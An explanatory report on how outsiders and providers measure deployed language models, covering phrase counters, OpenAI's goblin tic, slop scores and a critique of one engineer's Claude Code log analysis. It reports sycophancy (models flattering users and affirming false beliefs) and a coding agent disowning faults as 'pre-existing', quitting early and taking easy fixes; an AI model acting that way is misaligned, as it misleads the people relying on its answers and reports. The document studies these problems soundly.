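# Phrase counters, complaint threads, leaderboards and memes as measurements of deployed AI models

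## What a deployed model is, and how outsiders try to measure it

Large language models generate text in small pieces, called tokens, by estimating which token should come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run them on servers and sell access through chat apps, coding agents (programs in which a model edits files and runs commands), and an API (an interface through which other software sends requests). Providers test their models, and so do users, who tally overused phrases, file complaints, run the same test every morning, vote on answers and share prompts that make a model look foolish. These signals are quick and easy to collect, and some reveal real faults. In its September 2025 incident notice, *Model output quality*, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find two bugs. But these signals also mislead easily, because what appears on a user's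 screen depends on much more than the model itself.

### The layers between the weights and the user

In the narrow sense, a model is its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets and a provider stores in a file. A deployed model is everything users interact with, including the weights, the servers that run them, the settings and the surrounding product, so its behavior can change even when the weights don't. In April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic responded to complaints that Claude 3 had got worse by explaining that every server loaded the same frozen file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," Clinton wrote, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2024). That may well have been true at the time, but in September 2025 the company reported that three infrastructure bugs had intermittently worsened Claude's answers since August.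 According to passages of its postmortem that Willison quotes in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, each of which needs its own optimizations.

The parts of a deployed model closest to the weights are the chips and the inference engine, the software that loads the weights and computes the output. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models under six engines, keeping each model's weights, the hardware and the decoding settings constant. In the most extreme case, a small reasoning model answered 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly under the reference engine and 61.9% under another. On the same problems, three other models' scores changed by less than half a point. Commercial hosting adds further differences. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering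 the open model gpt-oss-120B and found that their scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, differed by up to 9.5 points. A host may also quantize a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer digits to save memory, and need not tell anyone.

Sampling comes next. For every possible next token *i* the model computes a score *z*, and the server draws a token with probability

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

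where *T*, the temperature, controls how much chance enters. A high temperature spreads the draw over many tokens. At zero the server always takes the top-scoring one, so the same question ought to bring the same answer every time. In practice it doesn't. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, researchers sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them agreed for 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts drifted apart from there. The cause was rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition slightly changes the sum, and the order depends on how many requests the server is handling together. Other people's traffic can therefore change an answer without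 anyone having decided anything. With software that fixes the order, all 1,000 answers matched.

The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that more thinking generally gives better output but takes longer and uses more tokens. The product team picks the default, which most users never change.

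A provider may also place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps use one in every conversation, and the company's periodic revisions to it do not apply to the API. Anthropic publishes one version for each current model, but not the versions used in chats with web search turned on. Someone who tests Claude through the API is therefore not testing what app users get.

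Agents also depend on a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, manages its memory and passes it instructions. Studies disagree about how much the harness matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks under one harness and 55.4% under another. But when *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models in three harnesses on 642 tasks, the choice of harness accounted for only 0.3% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task itself. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) also reran the same harness unchanged, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. On 45 hard tasks, swapping the harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning it unchanged. Some pairings of model and harness did show large effects.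 The harness OpenCode trailed its two rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model and beat one of them by 14 points with another. The average effect therefore looks small, and many published gaps are probably noise, but the harness may still matter to a user who works with one particular pairing.

Product settings are the outermost layer. Since August 2026, for instance, Claude's memory of past conversations has been on by default for individual plans and off for team and enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Two people who type the same question may therefore send the model quite different text.

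In an invented example, Marta keeps the books for a small firm and asks a chat app each morning to check a batch of invoices. On Tuesday night the provider lowers the app's default reasoning effort to shorten waits, and adds a line to the system prompt asking for replies of under a hundred words. On Wednesday the app no longer recomputes the tax on each invoice, and it misses an error that it would have caught on Monday. Marta posts that the model has got dumber. Her colleague Tom sends the same invoices to the same model through the API, using a script with a fixed effort setting and his own instructions. He sees nothing unusual and tells Marta that she is imagining it. The change Marta noticed is real, but it came from the app's effort setting and system prompt, not from the model's weights.

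Outsiders usually cannot settle such a dispute by looking anything up. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none lets outsiders verify that the system it serves is the one described in its published evaluations. None of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot uses. Model names don't reliably identify the version either. The Chinese company DeepSeek served ten documented releases over nineteen months under the single API name "deepseek-chat".

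### Quirk, drift and deliberate degradation

Complaints about a model tend to run together claims that need very different evidence.

The mildest claim is that the model has a quirk, a recurring habit that its makers did not intend, such as overusing a phrase. Testing this requires a rate (how often the habit appears in a given number of replies) and a comparison with other models or ordinary human writing. It doesn't require earlier data, because the claim covers only one period. Testers also have to check that the habit doesn't come from an instruction in the system prompt, since the makers may have asked for it.

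To claim that a deployed model has drifted is to claim that it behaves differently than it used to under the same product name. To support the claim, a tester needs to run the same prompts with the same settings on at least two dates, with enough repetitions on each date to know how much the answers vary anyway. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists lower accuracy, more refusals and broken output formats among the forms of drift, but an improvement is also drift. A test can detect drift without identifying its cause. The detector in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sends a model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities of the first token that comes back. In laboratory trials it detected changes as small as one step of additional training. By design, it does not distinguish new weights from a new system prompt or new chips, and it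 does not measure whether the model got better or worse.

The most serious accusation is that the provider degraded the model on purpose, usually to save money when demand is high. The accuser has to show that quality fell, that a decision by the provider caused the fall, and that the provider knew what it was doing. Outside tests can help with the first. A drop in scores at busy hours, week after week and for many users, would be suggestive, but proof of intent would have to come from internal records, employees or an admission. Anthropic denied the charge in the September 2025 notice, writing that "we never intentionally degrade model quality as a result of demand or other factors." Anthropic is an interested party and outsiders can't check its claim, but a measured drop wouldn't refute it, because a bug could produce the same drop.

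The accusation of deliberate degradation is also ambiguous, because it can mean that a company knowingly made its product worse or that it did so secretly. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding agent, Claude Code, after its own tests had shown that this gave slightly weaker results and much shorter waits. Anthropic accepted the loss of quality knowingly, but it announced the change inside the product, so the accusation fits only in the first sense.

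### Five kinds of informal signal

Phrase counts come from individual developers who run scripts over their own saved sessions to tally particular words. Ecosyste.ms' *absolutelyright.lol*, for example, describes a site that counts how often Claude Code has said "absolutely right" to one developer, and how often just "right".

Complaints come from users annoyed enough to write on forums, in bug trackers and on sites built to collect complaints. Outsiders count the posts or reports.

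Viral prompts are questions or tasks, often silly ones, that people on social media copy and try themselves. If anyone keeps a count, it is of screenshots and shares.

Hobbyists, companies and academics run repeated tests, giving a model a fixed set of tasks every day or every hour and recording how many it passes.

Leaderboards rank models by what a platform's users do. The French government's *compar:IA* (2026) collects people's preferences between answers, and OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many models, ranks models by the number of tokens they process.

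### Standards for judging them

A count means little without its denominator, the number of times the event could have occurred. Twenty appearances of "absolutely right" in a day are a tic if the model wrote forty replies, but barely noticeable if it wrote four thousand. Similarly, more users will bring more complaints even if the model's quality stays the same.

A claim that a model has changed also needs a baseline, an earlier measurement to compare with the new one. Many trackers start because people are already complaining, when it is too late to record the model's normal behavior. A baseline should include the normal variation between runs. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) applies this rule to quantized models by accounting for the answers that would flip without quantization before attributing any flips to it.

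Part of that wobble follows a simple formula. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95 in 100 intervals built this way will contain the true rate. If a model passes 40 tasks out of 50, its score is 80% and the interval runs from about 69% to 91%, so a score of 72% the next day is not good evidence that the model has changed. With 400 passes out of 500, the interval narrows to between 76.5% and 83.5%. The formula works badly for very small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%, where statisticians use other intervals. It also assumes that the trials are independent. A thousand replies collected from one developer working on one project carry much less information than a thousand independent observations, so an interval that treats them as independent will be much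 too narrow.

Confounding occurs when something else changes along with the thing under study. While Anthropic was dealing with its bugs in September 2025, OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which Willison (2025) considered the first truly competitive rival to Claude for writing code in over a year. Some users may have thought less of Claude because they now had something better to compare it with. The bugs were also real, and both explanations can be true. Confounding affects votes too. On *compar:IA*, open models at first ran without system prompts while commercial models typically had them, so the votes partly reflected the prompts. The standard remedy is an A/B test, in which the provider gives randomly chosen users a new version and leaves the rest on the old one, but outsiders can't run that test on somebody else's product.

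Sensitivity is the probability that an instrument detects a real change of a given size. It is often lower than people expect. Liu and Han estimate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the instrument signals a change when the model has not changed. A daily test that raises an alarm whenever a score falls outside the 95% range will do so about 18 times a year on an unchanged model. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but the test then misses more real changes unless it also uses more runs. Social media makes false alarms more visible, because people who get an alarm have more reason to post than people who don't. If a thousand people each run such a test once on an unchanged model, about fifty will get an alarm.

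Finally, a count is valid if it measures what people think it measures. A count of "absolutely right" may not measure flattery, as many readers would assume, because a model could drop the phrase and still agree with everything, or use it only when the user is right. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows two checks from the social sciences. Different measures of the same trait should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and a measure should not track unrelated traits (discriminant validity). A flattery counter would pass if it agreed with other tests of flattery and did not merely track how talkative the model was. Professional evaluations can have validity problems too. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, in part because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…".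 The model scored 95% after researchers fixed the test and used a less restrictive harness, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

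## Counting phrases

In 2025, programmers who used Claude Code complained that it kept telling them "You're absolutely right!" In *Bug Report*, the GitHub user pr337h4m wrote that version 1.0.51 did so "on a sizeable fraction of responses" and called it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them without good reason. pr337h4m suggested that Anthropic either make the model less sycophantic, through more training or a new system prompt, or just remove the phrases. Readers of the programmers' forum Hacker News gave pr337h4m's post *Claude says "You're absolutely right!" about everything* 773 points. Many people evidently recognized or enjoyed the complaint, but nobody can work out from their votes how large the "sizeable fraction" was.

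### One developer's counter

The developer behind absolutelyright.lol, who uses the GitHub name yoavf, created its code repository on September 4, 2025. In the project description, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, yoavf jokingly calls the project "a scientifically rigorous tracking system" for how often Claude Code "validates my life choices". The sample consists of yoavf's own sessions.

Claude Code saves those sessions in a folder on the user's computer. According to the counting program's documentation, *Claude "Absolutely Right" Counter Script*, the program searches the saved conversations for two patterns. The first is "You're absolutely right" or "You are absolutely right", and the second is the same without "absolutely". No phrase can match both, because the second pattern requires "right" to come straight after "You're" or "You are". One script processes old sessions, and another processes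 everything from the current day and then watches for new sessions. The program then sends the website the date and the two counts, with an optional password.

The upload does not include the number of messages, so the counts can't be converted to a rate per message. But the share of matches that contain "absolutely" can be compared across days, regardless of how much yoavf worked. The documentation's sample upload has five matches for "absolutely right" and twelve for plain "right", so the share is 5 of 17, or 29%. A fall in that share would suggest that Claude Code had moved to milder wording.

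The patterns are too narrow to match "You're completely right" or the "absolutely correct" that pr337h4m also complained about. As written, they require a capital Y and a straight apostrophe, so a change in typography alone could lower the count unless the code handles other forms. They also count harmless sentences such as "You are right to keep a backup."

The count could fall to zero even if a new model hadn't dropped the habit, though most visitors would conclude that it had. yoavf might have been on holiday, or might have added a standing instruction never to use the phrase. The model might have switched to "Good catch." An update to Claude Code might have moved the session files, so that the script found nothing to read. The display could also be wrong. yoavfr's *Minimal Content*, a saved copy of the site's front page, reads "Claude Code said it 0 times today", which may be a real zero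 or just what the page shows before the number loads.

Light use can easily produce a zero by itself. If the phrase appears in a share *p* of replies, and the replies are independent, the probability of finding none in *n* replies is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If "absolutely right" normally appears in 5% of replies, the chance of a zero count is 36% on a day with 20 replies and about 1 in 30,000 on a day with 200. A zero is therefore strong evidence of some change on the busy day but hardly any evidence on the quiet one. Publishing the number of messages would let visitors to the website tell which kind of day it was, and would also expose a broken script. Somebody would still have to read a few of the replies to catch a substitute phrase.

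### OpenAI's goblins

A provider can count phrases across all its traffic and search its own training for the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on April 29, 2026, describes how the company did both for a stranger habit.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its metaphors and asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. The discovery depended partly on the researcher happening to notice the words, since users had complained about tone and a counter for "absolutely right" would have missed both.

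With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed many more creatures, and OpenAI looked again. This time it broke the count down by personality, a ChatGPT setting that lets users choose a style of conversation. One of the options, "Nerdy", came with a system prompt that described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses therefore contained 33.3% of the mentions, and the ratio between the two rates is

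$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

An average Nerdy response thus mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as an average response elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that a fashion picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. But Boing Boing's *ChatGPT goblin infestation explained* noted that goblins also appeared in responses from the "quirky" and "cynical" personalities, though not from "efficient" and "professional".

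OpenAI's text gives relative rises and shares but no absolute rate, such as goblins per million responses. (One of its charts tracks the prevalence of the two words in production.) A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many, which could be from 4 to 11 per million or from 4 to 11 per thousand. The difference matters to anyone trying to detect such a habit from outside. Suppose, for illustration, that one ChatGPT response in 10,000 mentioned a goblin, and none did so more than once. Given the published shares, the rate would be about 1 in 375 under Nerdy and 1 in 29,000 elsewhere. Someone who never chose Nerdy could use ChatGPT for years without seeing a goblin mentioned, so a tracker that covered only that person's chats would find few mentions, if any.

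The system prompt explained part of the pattern, since a request for playfulness invites playful metaphors. OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring system rewards some of them, and the model shifts toward the kind that scores well. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from this stage that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward intended to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that these answers scored higher only because they came from tasks that tend to earn high rewards. The figure shows that the reward usually favored the creature words, but OpenAI doesn't report how strongly it favored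 them or how many datasets it audited.

This still didn't explain the goblins that appeared without the Nerdy prompt, because OpenAI had applied the reward only with that prompt. OpenAI tracked the mention rate during training under both conditions, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it. Something else in the training could in principle have raised both rates, and OpenAI describes no rerun without the reward, which would have been the cleanest test. Given the audit, though, OpenAI's explanation is by far the most likely.

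OpenAI also described how such a habit can reinforce itself. The reward favors playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often as training continues. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate examples, and this makes the model even more likely to use the word. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too. Most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate, but a counting script could not have established that without someone reading the sentences.

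OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which reduced GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins. It also removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. These last two measures came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. For Codex, OpenAI instead instructed the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted by Boing Boing. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without this instruction, for users who wanted the goblin mentions back.

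### Lists and scores of overused words

The goblin and "absolutely right" counts began with words somebody had already noticed. Another approach is to compare a model's whole vocabulary with human writing and pick out the words the model overuses.

The first famous find was "delve". Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the history in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, a review of research and public discussion. In 2024, Juzek and Ward identified 21 words by following trends in scientific abstracts and comparing human abstracts with GPT-3.5's. Kobak and colleagues then examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of those published in 2024. That estimate covers the literature as a whole, so it can't show whether a model was used on any particular abstract. It also doesn't describe the vocabulary of current models.

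For fiction, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, worked out a way to profile one model at a time. They gave each model creative writing prompts from Reddit and collected 2,000 outputs. For every word, and for sequences of two and three words, they calculated

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

where *f* is the frequency of the pattern *p* in the model's writing or in human writing. With Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" came out at 85,513 times its human frequency. The sequence "heart hammered ribs" (the researchers drop small words such as "against") reached 1,192 times. They also counted sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y", which were 6.3 times as prevalent in some models as in human writing.

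The phrases with the largest ratios are not necessarily a model's worst habits, because a ratio becomes enormous when people almost never use the phrase, as with an unusual name. If people use a phrase once in 100 million words and a model uses it once in 100,000, the ratio is 1,000, but a reader would see the phrase only about once in a novel's length of the model's text. People write "It's not X, it's Y" fairly often, so a model that uses it six times as often may be much more noticeable.

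The ratios also depend on the human text used for comparison. For single words, Paech and colleagues compared stories written by models with wordfreq, a list of word frequencies in general language. Human novelists also use "stammered" more than most people do, so that word's ratio of 2,043 would probably be smaller against a baseline of fiction. The comparison for longer sequences was fairer because it used Reddit stories and books from Project Gutenberg, although most Gutenberg books are old.

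Paech's *Slop Forensics Toolkit* is software that pools results from several models into public lists of overused words and phrases. ("Slop" is the popular term for formulaic AI writing.) The toolkit also draws family trees of models based on the words they share. In the Antislop research, overused words were similar within a family of models and different between families, so a pooled list will suit some models better than others.

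The EQ-Bench website condenses lists like these into a single number, the Slop Score. According to Wu and colleagues, the score combines overused words, contrast constructions and three-word sequences in creative writing and essays. The weights are published, so anyone can check why a model scored badly. Other developers have built their own scorers. The sample output of one, *slop score*, shows 3.31 overused words per thousand in a text of 2,116 words, or seven in total. If these words occur at random, a count of seven is compatible with a long-run average of about 3 to 14 in a text of that length, so two chapters by the same model could receive quite different scores.

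Some tools also estimate whether AI wrote a text. *SLOP Detector*, which builds on the EQ-Bench method, shows a sample output that counts three uses of "delve", two of "tapestry" and one contrast, and labels the text "Likely AI-generated with some editing". A word list can't support that verdict, because people write this way too. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) also points out that readers can perceive human writing as slop and that much AI writing doesn't seem like slop to them.

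Models that avoid clichés don't necessarily write well either. NC-Bench's *AI-isms* ranks 118 models on such habits as part of a creative writing test. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite comes first with 93.39% but scores only 82.35% on creative writing overall. The reasoning version of GPT-5.4 comes third on AI-isms and scores 91.17% on creative writing. Tramel (2026), in *Slop Guard*, decided against using a language model to judge the writing, finding this slow, expensive, inconsistent and "a little circular". Tramel built a mechanical checker that looks for the density and repetition of certain constructions, on the grounds that any one of them is fine and might come from a human writer.

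Wu and colleagues make a similar allowance in their definition of a verbal tic, a recurrent pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". They propose two rates. The first is the share of eligible replies that contain the pattern, which is the figure absolutelyright.lol can't provide. The second counts only replies in which human annotators judge at least one use unnecessary or inappropriate:

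$$U = \frac{\text{replies with an unwarranted use}}{\text{all eligible replies}}$$

A model that writes "You're right" in 30% of its replies, nearly always to people who are right, uses the phrase often but rarely says it to people who are wrong. Measuring how often it tells people they're right when they're wrong takes far more work than counting the phrase, because people have to read the replies, and they will sometimes disagree.

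Reply length can distort either rate, because longer replies give any phrase more chances to appear. A model that starts writing longer replies will therefore seem to have acquired more tics. The choice of text to count can also distort the rates. Wu and colleagues cite a Chinese forum thread about recurring openers in the visible reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which the thread's contributors distinguished from its final answers. A script that mixed the two would count a habit that people who read only the answers never see. Phrase lists also work poorly across languages. English marker words are of little use for Chinese. Some Chinese users complain about empty contrasts in AI writing, but one writer on the social network Weibo objected that ordinary human prose is full of them.

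There is little systematic evidence about current models. Wu and colleagues checked the offerings of eight developers up to October 1, 2026, and found few comparable measurements of the newest releases. They mostly found posts by individual users, often without the prompts or the replies. Many of these posts praised the newer models for clearer prose.

### When a phrase stands for a trait

pr337h4m's two remedies would do different things, because a model that loses the phrase may go on agreeing in other words. Whether "absolutely right" is any guide to sycophancy depends on when the model uses it.

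Testing whether a phrase is a sign that a model has given in to a false claim requires comparing replies where it did with replies where it didn't. Suppose, in a hypothetical sample of 1,000 replies to users who have just contradicted the model, that the user is wrong and the model gives in anyway in 100. If "You're absolutely right" appears in 60 of those 100 replies and in 540 of the other 900, it appears in 60% of both groups and doesn't help identify the replies where the model gave in to a false claim. If it appears in only 90 of the other 900, then 60 of its 150 uses, or 40%, are in replies where the model gave in to a false claim, compared with 10% of replies overall, so the phrase is a useful warning sign. In both cases, the model would still give in 100 times if the developer deleted every instance of the phrase.

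Researchers who want to measure sycophancy therefore look at behavior. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of an automatic classifier that judged whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophantic behavior in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, rising to 25% when the subject was relationships and 38% when it was spirituality. These are rates, so they can be compared across subjects. But they depend on the classifier's judgment, which can be wrong in ways that a search for two words can't. SycEval, a test that Wu and colleagues describe, partly avoids this problem by using questions with known answers. It separates changes of mind toward the truth from changes toward a falsehood, so a model isn't penalized for telling users they are right when they are.

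Phrases can still be signs of a deeper trait, because training can change tone and substance together. Wu and colleagues summarize an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer versions made more errors on consequential tasks, by 10 to 30 percentage points, and more often affirmed false beliefs, particularly when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. The experiment doesn't establish that any single phrase predicts sycophancy, but it gives developers a reason to run behavioral tests when a model suddenly becomes more effusive. Ordinary evaluations can miss a shift toward flattery, as OpenAI had already learned in 2025 from a GPT-4o update it had to roll back.

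The connection gets weaker once somebody starts to suppress the phrase. Software can do this very precisely. Paech and colleagues built a sampler that monitors the text as a model generates it. When a banned phrase appears, the sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The new probability is

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

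where *s*, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the ban. In their worked example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving and "tapestry" is on the banned list. The word starts with a probability of 0.99, and a ban of strength 0.2 cuts it to 0.0099. The next candidate, "mural", has a probability of just 0.0005. The sampler considers only words at least a tenth as probable as the leading one, so "mural" drops out and "tapestry" stays. With a gentle ban, then, the model can still use a word when the subject demands it.

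At full strength the sampler removed every banned pattern from Gemma's stories, even with 8,000 patterns on the list, and an AI judge rated the writing slightly better than before. However, it cut generation speed by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list. To avoid this slowdown, the researchers also trained the bans into the model's weights, which removed 83% to 92% of the banned patterns. The judge's ratings stayed about the same, and scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by about three points at most. A developer can therefore remove thousands of phrases from a model's writing while keeping most of its measured abilities about the same.

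Paech and colleagues did not test whether the altered models flattered people less, and their method gives no reason to expect that they would. Wu and colleagues warn that banning words can change a reply's wording without changing the model's judgments. Earlier research that Paech and colleagues cite found that models get around bans with small changes of spelling or closely related words. If a model stopped saying "You're absolutely right", it could flatter users with "You're right to push back on that" instead, and a public counter tracking the first phrase would still show an improvement.

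Removing the phrase might make a model give in to false claims less often. A model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a reply that opens with "You're absolutely right" may be more likely to go on to agree. Researchers could test this by running SycEval on the same model with and without a ban on agreeable openings. If the model gave in less often with the ban, the openings were contributing to the problem rather than only accompanying it.

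OpenAI used both kinds of repair on the goblins. It removed the reward and filtered the training data, which addressed the cause, at least for later models. The instruction in Codex didn't change GPT-5.5's weights, so a user could bring the goblins back by deleting it. Neither repair necessarily addressed the original complaint that GPT-5.1 was too familiar with people, and OpenAI's account doesn't report whether that changed.

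## Analysing one team's session logs

The session files that Claude Code saves record the model's wording and its tool calls, such as reading a file, searching the code, making an edit or running a command. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, complained on GitHub that nobody could trust Claude Code with complex engineering any more, citing such records as evidence. The logs belonged to the programmer Ben Vanik. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) gives the full analysis, which covers 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 thinking blocks, the passages in which the model reasons before it acts.

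Vanik's agents did systems programming, including drivers for graphics chips, and often ran for half an hour or more without help. The analysis divides January 30 to April 1 into four periods.

| Measure | "Good" (Jan 30–Feb 12) | "Transition" (Feb 13–Mar 7) | "Degraded" (Mar 8–23) | "Late" (from Mar 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | not given |
| Edits to a file not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | not given |
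| Whole-file rewrites, as a share of all changes | 4.9% | not given | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Reversals per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| "Simplest" per 1,000 tool calls | 2.7 | not given | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| User interrupts per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

Reversals are phrases such as "oh wait" and "let me reconsider". The word "simplest" is included because Vanik associated it with Claude choosing an easy fix over a correct one. Interrupts are the times Vanik pressed Escape to stop the model.

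The figures in every row changed in the direction Vanik complained about, and the first row counts recorded events, so it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the model's prose. But no row measures whether the finished code worked. Reading less before editing probably leads to more mistakes, and Vanik described some, such as new code inserted between a function and the comment explaining it. The analysis doesn't count those mistakes or give test results from before and after.

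### Estimating the length of hidden thinking

Vanik's explanation was that Claude had less room to think. Up to March 4, the logs contained the text of every thinking block. The text was missing from 1.5% of blocks on March 5, 58% on March 8, and all of them from March 12. Each block still had a signature, a coded string that lets Anthropic's servers verify the block later, and longer thinking came with longer signatures.

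In the 7,146 blocks that had both, the correlation between the two lengths was 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Squaring it gives

$$0.971^2 \approx 0.94$$

so signature length accounted for about 94% of the variation in the length of the text. The published figures imply about 2.65 characters of signature for each character of thinking. By this method, the median block was about 2,200 characters long up to February 8, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 after March 12.

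The February drop is the most reliable part of the analysis, because the thinking text was still visible and anyone with the logs could measure it directly. The later figures assume that signatures still related to thinking in the same way after the text disappeared, which nobody outside Anthropic could check.

Even if the estimates are right, they only partly fit Vanik's theory. The summary of the analysis links the decline in quality to the hiding of the text, but files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the following week, before any blocks were hidden. From early March onward, the estimated length of thinking stayed roughly level while interrupts kept rising, from 1.9 per 1,000 tool calls to 11.4. Something other than the length of thinking must account for much of this rise.

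### The stop-phrase script

Claude Code lets users run a script whenever the model tries to finish its turn. Vanik's script searched the model's last message for phrases such as "good stopping point", "should I continue" and "not caused by my". If it found one, it sent Claude back to work with a reprimand. The most striking result was that the script matched 173 times between March 8 and March 25 and, according to the analysis, never before then.

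That zero means little unless Vanik also ran the script on the earlier logs, because a live script can't record messages sent before it was written. The analysis describes no such run. It treats the script's existence as evidence in itself, on the grounds that nobody had needed one before. Vanik added each phrase after an incident in which Claude used it, so the list was bound to match March's messages better than January's.

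Another table in the same analysis casts doubt on the count of zero excuses before March 8. It shows that Vanik had to correct Claude for disowning a problem 6 times before that date and 13 times after. The six earlier corrections suggest that Claude was already making such excuses.

Running the script on the old logs would show whether the match rate changed. Based on the published shares, Claude made roughly 97,000 tool calls in the degraded period, and the daily log shows 147 matches by March 23, or about 1.5 per 1,000 calls. At that rate, the roughly 125,000 calls in the two earlier periods would contain around 190 matches. If the script found none, Vanik would have very strong evidence of a change.

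The totals also disagree. The table that breaks the 173 matches down by type adds up to 149, and the daily log adds up to 176, even though it covers only some of the projects. The differences barely affect the argument, but they suggest that nobody checked the sums before publication.

Like the counters of "absolutely right", the script catches harmless sentences. "I fixed the existing bug" would trigger it, as would a remark that a function was getting long. Its strictest rule forbids Claude to call any failure "pre-existing", because all tests passed in the shared version of the code. But Vanik was running many agents at once, and one agent may well have run into a fault that another had just introduced. Excuses of this kind made up 73 of the 149 matches in the table.

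The script doesn't need to be a good measurement to keep an agent working. Vanik's proposal that Anthropic monitor such matches across all users as an early warning is also reasonable, but it would need a fixed list of phrases and a count of how many times the model ended a turn.

### Comparing different kinds of work

Claw Times quotes Laurenzo as calling the setting a "very consistent, high complexity work environment". It was complex, but Vanik's account shows that it was not consistent.

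In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. In early March, encouraged by the results, Vanik moved to five to ten or more at once, across ten projects. The number of recorded edits grew about thirteenfold, from roughly 1,160 in the good period to roughly 14,900 in the degraded period. These totals are inferred from the edits to unread files, which numbered 72 (6.2% of all edits) in the good period and 5,028 (33.7%) in the degraded period.

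If the 1,160 baseline edits were independent, the 95% interval around 6.2% would run from about 4.8% to 7.6%. Edits in one session resemble each other, but even allowing for that, chance is a poor explanation for the gap between 6.2% and 33.7%. A bigger problem than the small baseline is that the two groups of edits come from different projects and different ways of working, either of which could change how much an agent needs to read.

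Subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for smaller jobs such as research, may have distorted the count. They made 26% of the requests in March. If a subagent read a file and the main agent then edited it, the analysis may have counted the edit as one made without reading the file. Vanik doesn't explain how such edits were counted, or how recent a reading had to be for a file to count as "recently read".

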